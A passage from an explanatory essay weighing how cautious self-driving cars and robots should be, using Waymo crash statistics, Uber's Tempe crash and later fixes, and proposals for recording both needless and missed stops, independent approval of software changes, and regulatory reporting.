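Operators can answer that too much caution also hurts people, and Waymo has a safety record to support this. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Rivers cites another Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, for example, Waymo would have about 0.5, and a ban that moved a million miles of trips to human drivers would add about 2.5.

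Sudden stops also put people in the vehicles behind at risk. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many followed needless braking, so the count supports the operators' point only weakly.

The reply is a good argument for letting the cars drive, but it does little to show how cautious they should be. A fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers could still do better by stopping more readily at a line of cones. Waymo's figures also combine every kind of road, and the company began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles.

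The lack of collisions at the closed lanes is not very reassuring either. If the 11 incidents were independent, the true collision rate could still be up to 24% per incident, at 95% confidence. A collision would often endanger construction workers on foot, who did not choose to ride in the car.

### Recording both kinds of error

An operator can correct part of the bias towards boldness by recording missed stops as carefully as needless ones. After lowering a threshold, the operator can keep running the old one without letting it control the car, and have people review each scene where the old threshold would have made the car stop.

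In the invented fleet, cutting stops from 500 a month to 250 adds 0.08 injuries a month, or about one a year, so evidence from injuries alone would take years to gather. But if there are 50 close calls for every injury, reviewers should find about four close calls a month among the 250 scenes where the cars no longer stop, which would provide evidence within weeks. The ratio of 50 is a guess, and an operator would have to check it against its own records.

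After the Tempe crash, Uber shortened the one-second suppression period in stages while watching for needless hard braking, then removed it altogether. It reported no increase in false alarms. Its cars were by then limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. Still, the test shows that an operator can measure how much needless braking caution causes before deciding that it is too much.

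Records are useful only if someone has to act on them. Uber had trained its drivers to expect people crossing in the middle of the road, but it never designed the software to account for them.

### Who approves a change

One way to make someone act is to require approval from people who aren't responsible for the development schedule. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, made its operational safety and training teams independent of development and testing, and let any employee ask to suspend testing.

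Waymo has internal committees for this purpose, and they can act quickly. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. But the cars were back on freeways within six weeks, and the autumn incidents followed. In November the DMV took them off California's freeways, before Waymo paused the service elsewhere. A company's own committee may know the software better than a regulator, but it has more to gain from keeping the service running.

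An approval rule that covered only thresholds would have missed the school-bus fault because, as far as Waymo's filing shows, nobody lowered a threshold. A change in how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour triggered a feature that had not caused this problem before. A more useful rule would require testing every software release on a fixed set of scenes in which the car has to stay stopped, such as a school bus with its lights flashing or an officer who disappears behind a lorry. People outside the development team should choose the scenes. They should also include some in which the car has to move, because otherwise a car that never moved would pass.

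Approval also takes time, which matters when the change is a repair. Waymo decided to fix the school-bus fault on 30 October 2025 and began installing the new software six days later. An operator could let engineers make a robot more cautious immediately and review the change afterwards, but require approval before they make it less cautious. This would suit a household robot well, but it is less safe for a car because a more cautious car may block an ambulance. For cars, the review would have to follow within days.

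### What companies should have to report

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if they see the records. When Herzberg died, NHTSA asked companies for safety self-assessments but did not require them, and Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing with a driver on board. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

Crash reports alone would leave out all 11 closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall, since Waymo reported no collisions. They would also leave out most needless stops. Cities often count those themselves, because blocked streets delay their buses and fire engines. A regulator that received only the cities' complaints would have the same lopsided evidence as the fleet operator in the example, and might press companies to make their cars less cautious. In April 2025, California's DMV proposed rules that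 would require companies to report immobilized vehicles and hard braking as well. If companies also had to report when cars entered closed roads or failed to stay stopped, the reports would cover both kinds of error.

A company that looks hard for its mistakes will report more of them than a careless one, which gives companies a reason not to look. Shared definitions, per-mile figures and occasional checks of the raw recordings would weaken that incentive.

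None of these duties would apply to the owner of a workshop or household robot who switches off a safeguard because it keeps interrupting the work. The German survey suggests that the best protection in such cases is to give people less reason to switch safeguards off, for example by providing a slow mode for setting up a machine while its guard is open.

Better recognition can have the same effect. Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the deceleration that counted as an emergency under the old design, would have stopped the car in time. The replay is a generous test, because Uber already knew what the software had to detect. But a car that recognizes a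 hazard that early can brake gently, so a false alarm delays its passengers by a few seconds instead of subjecting them to a violent stop.
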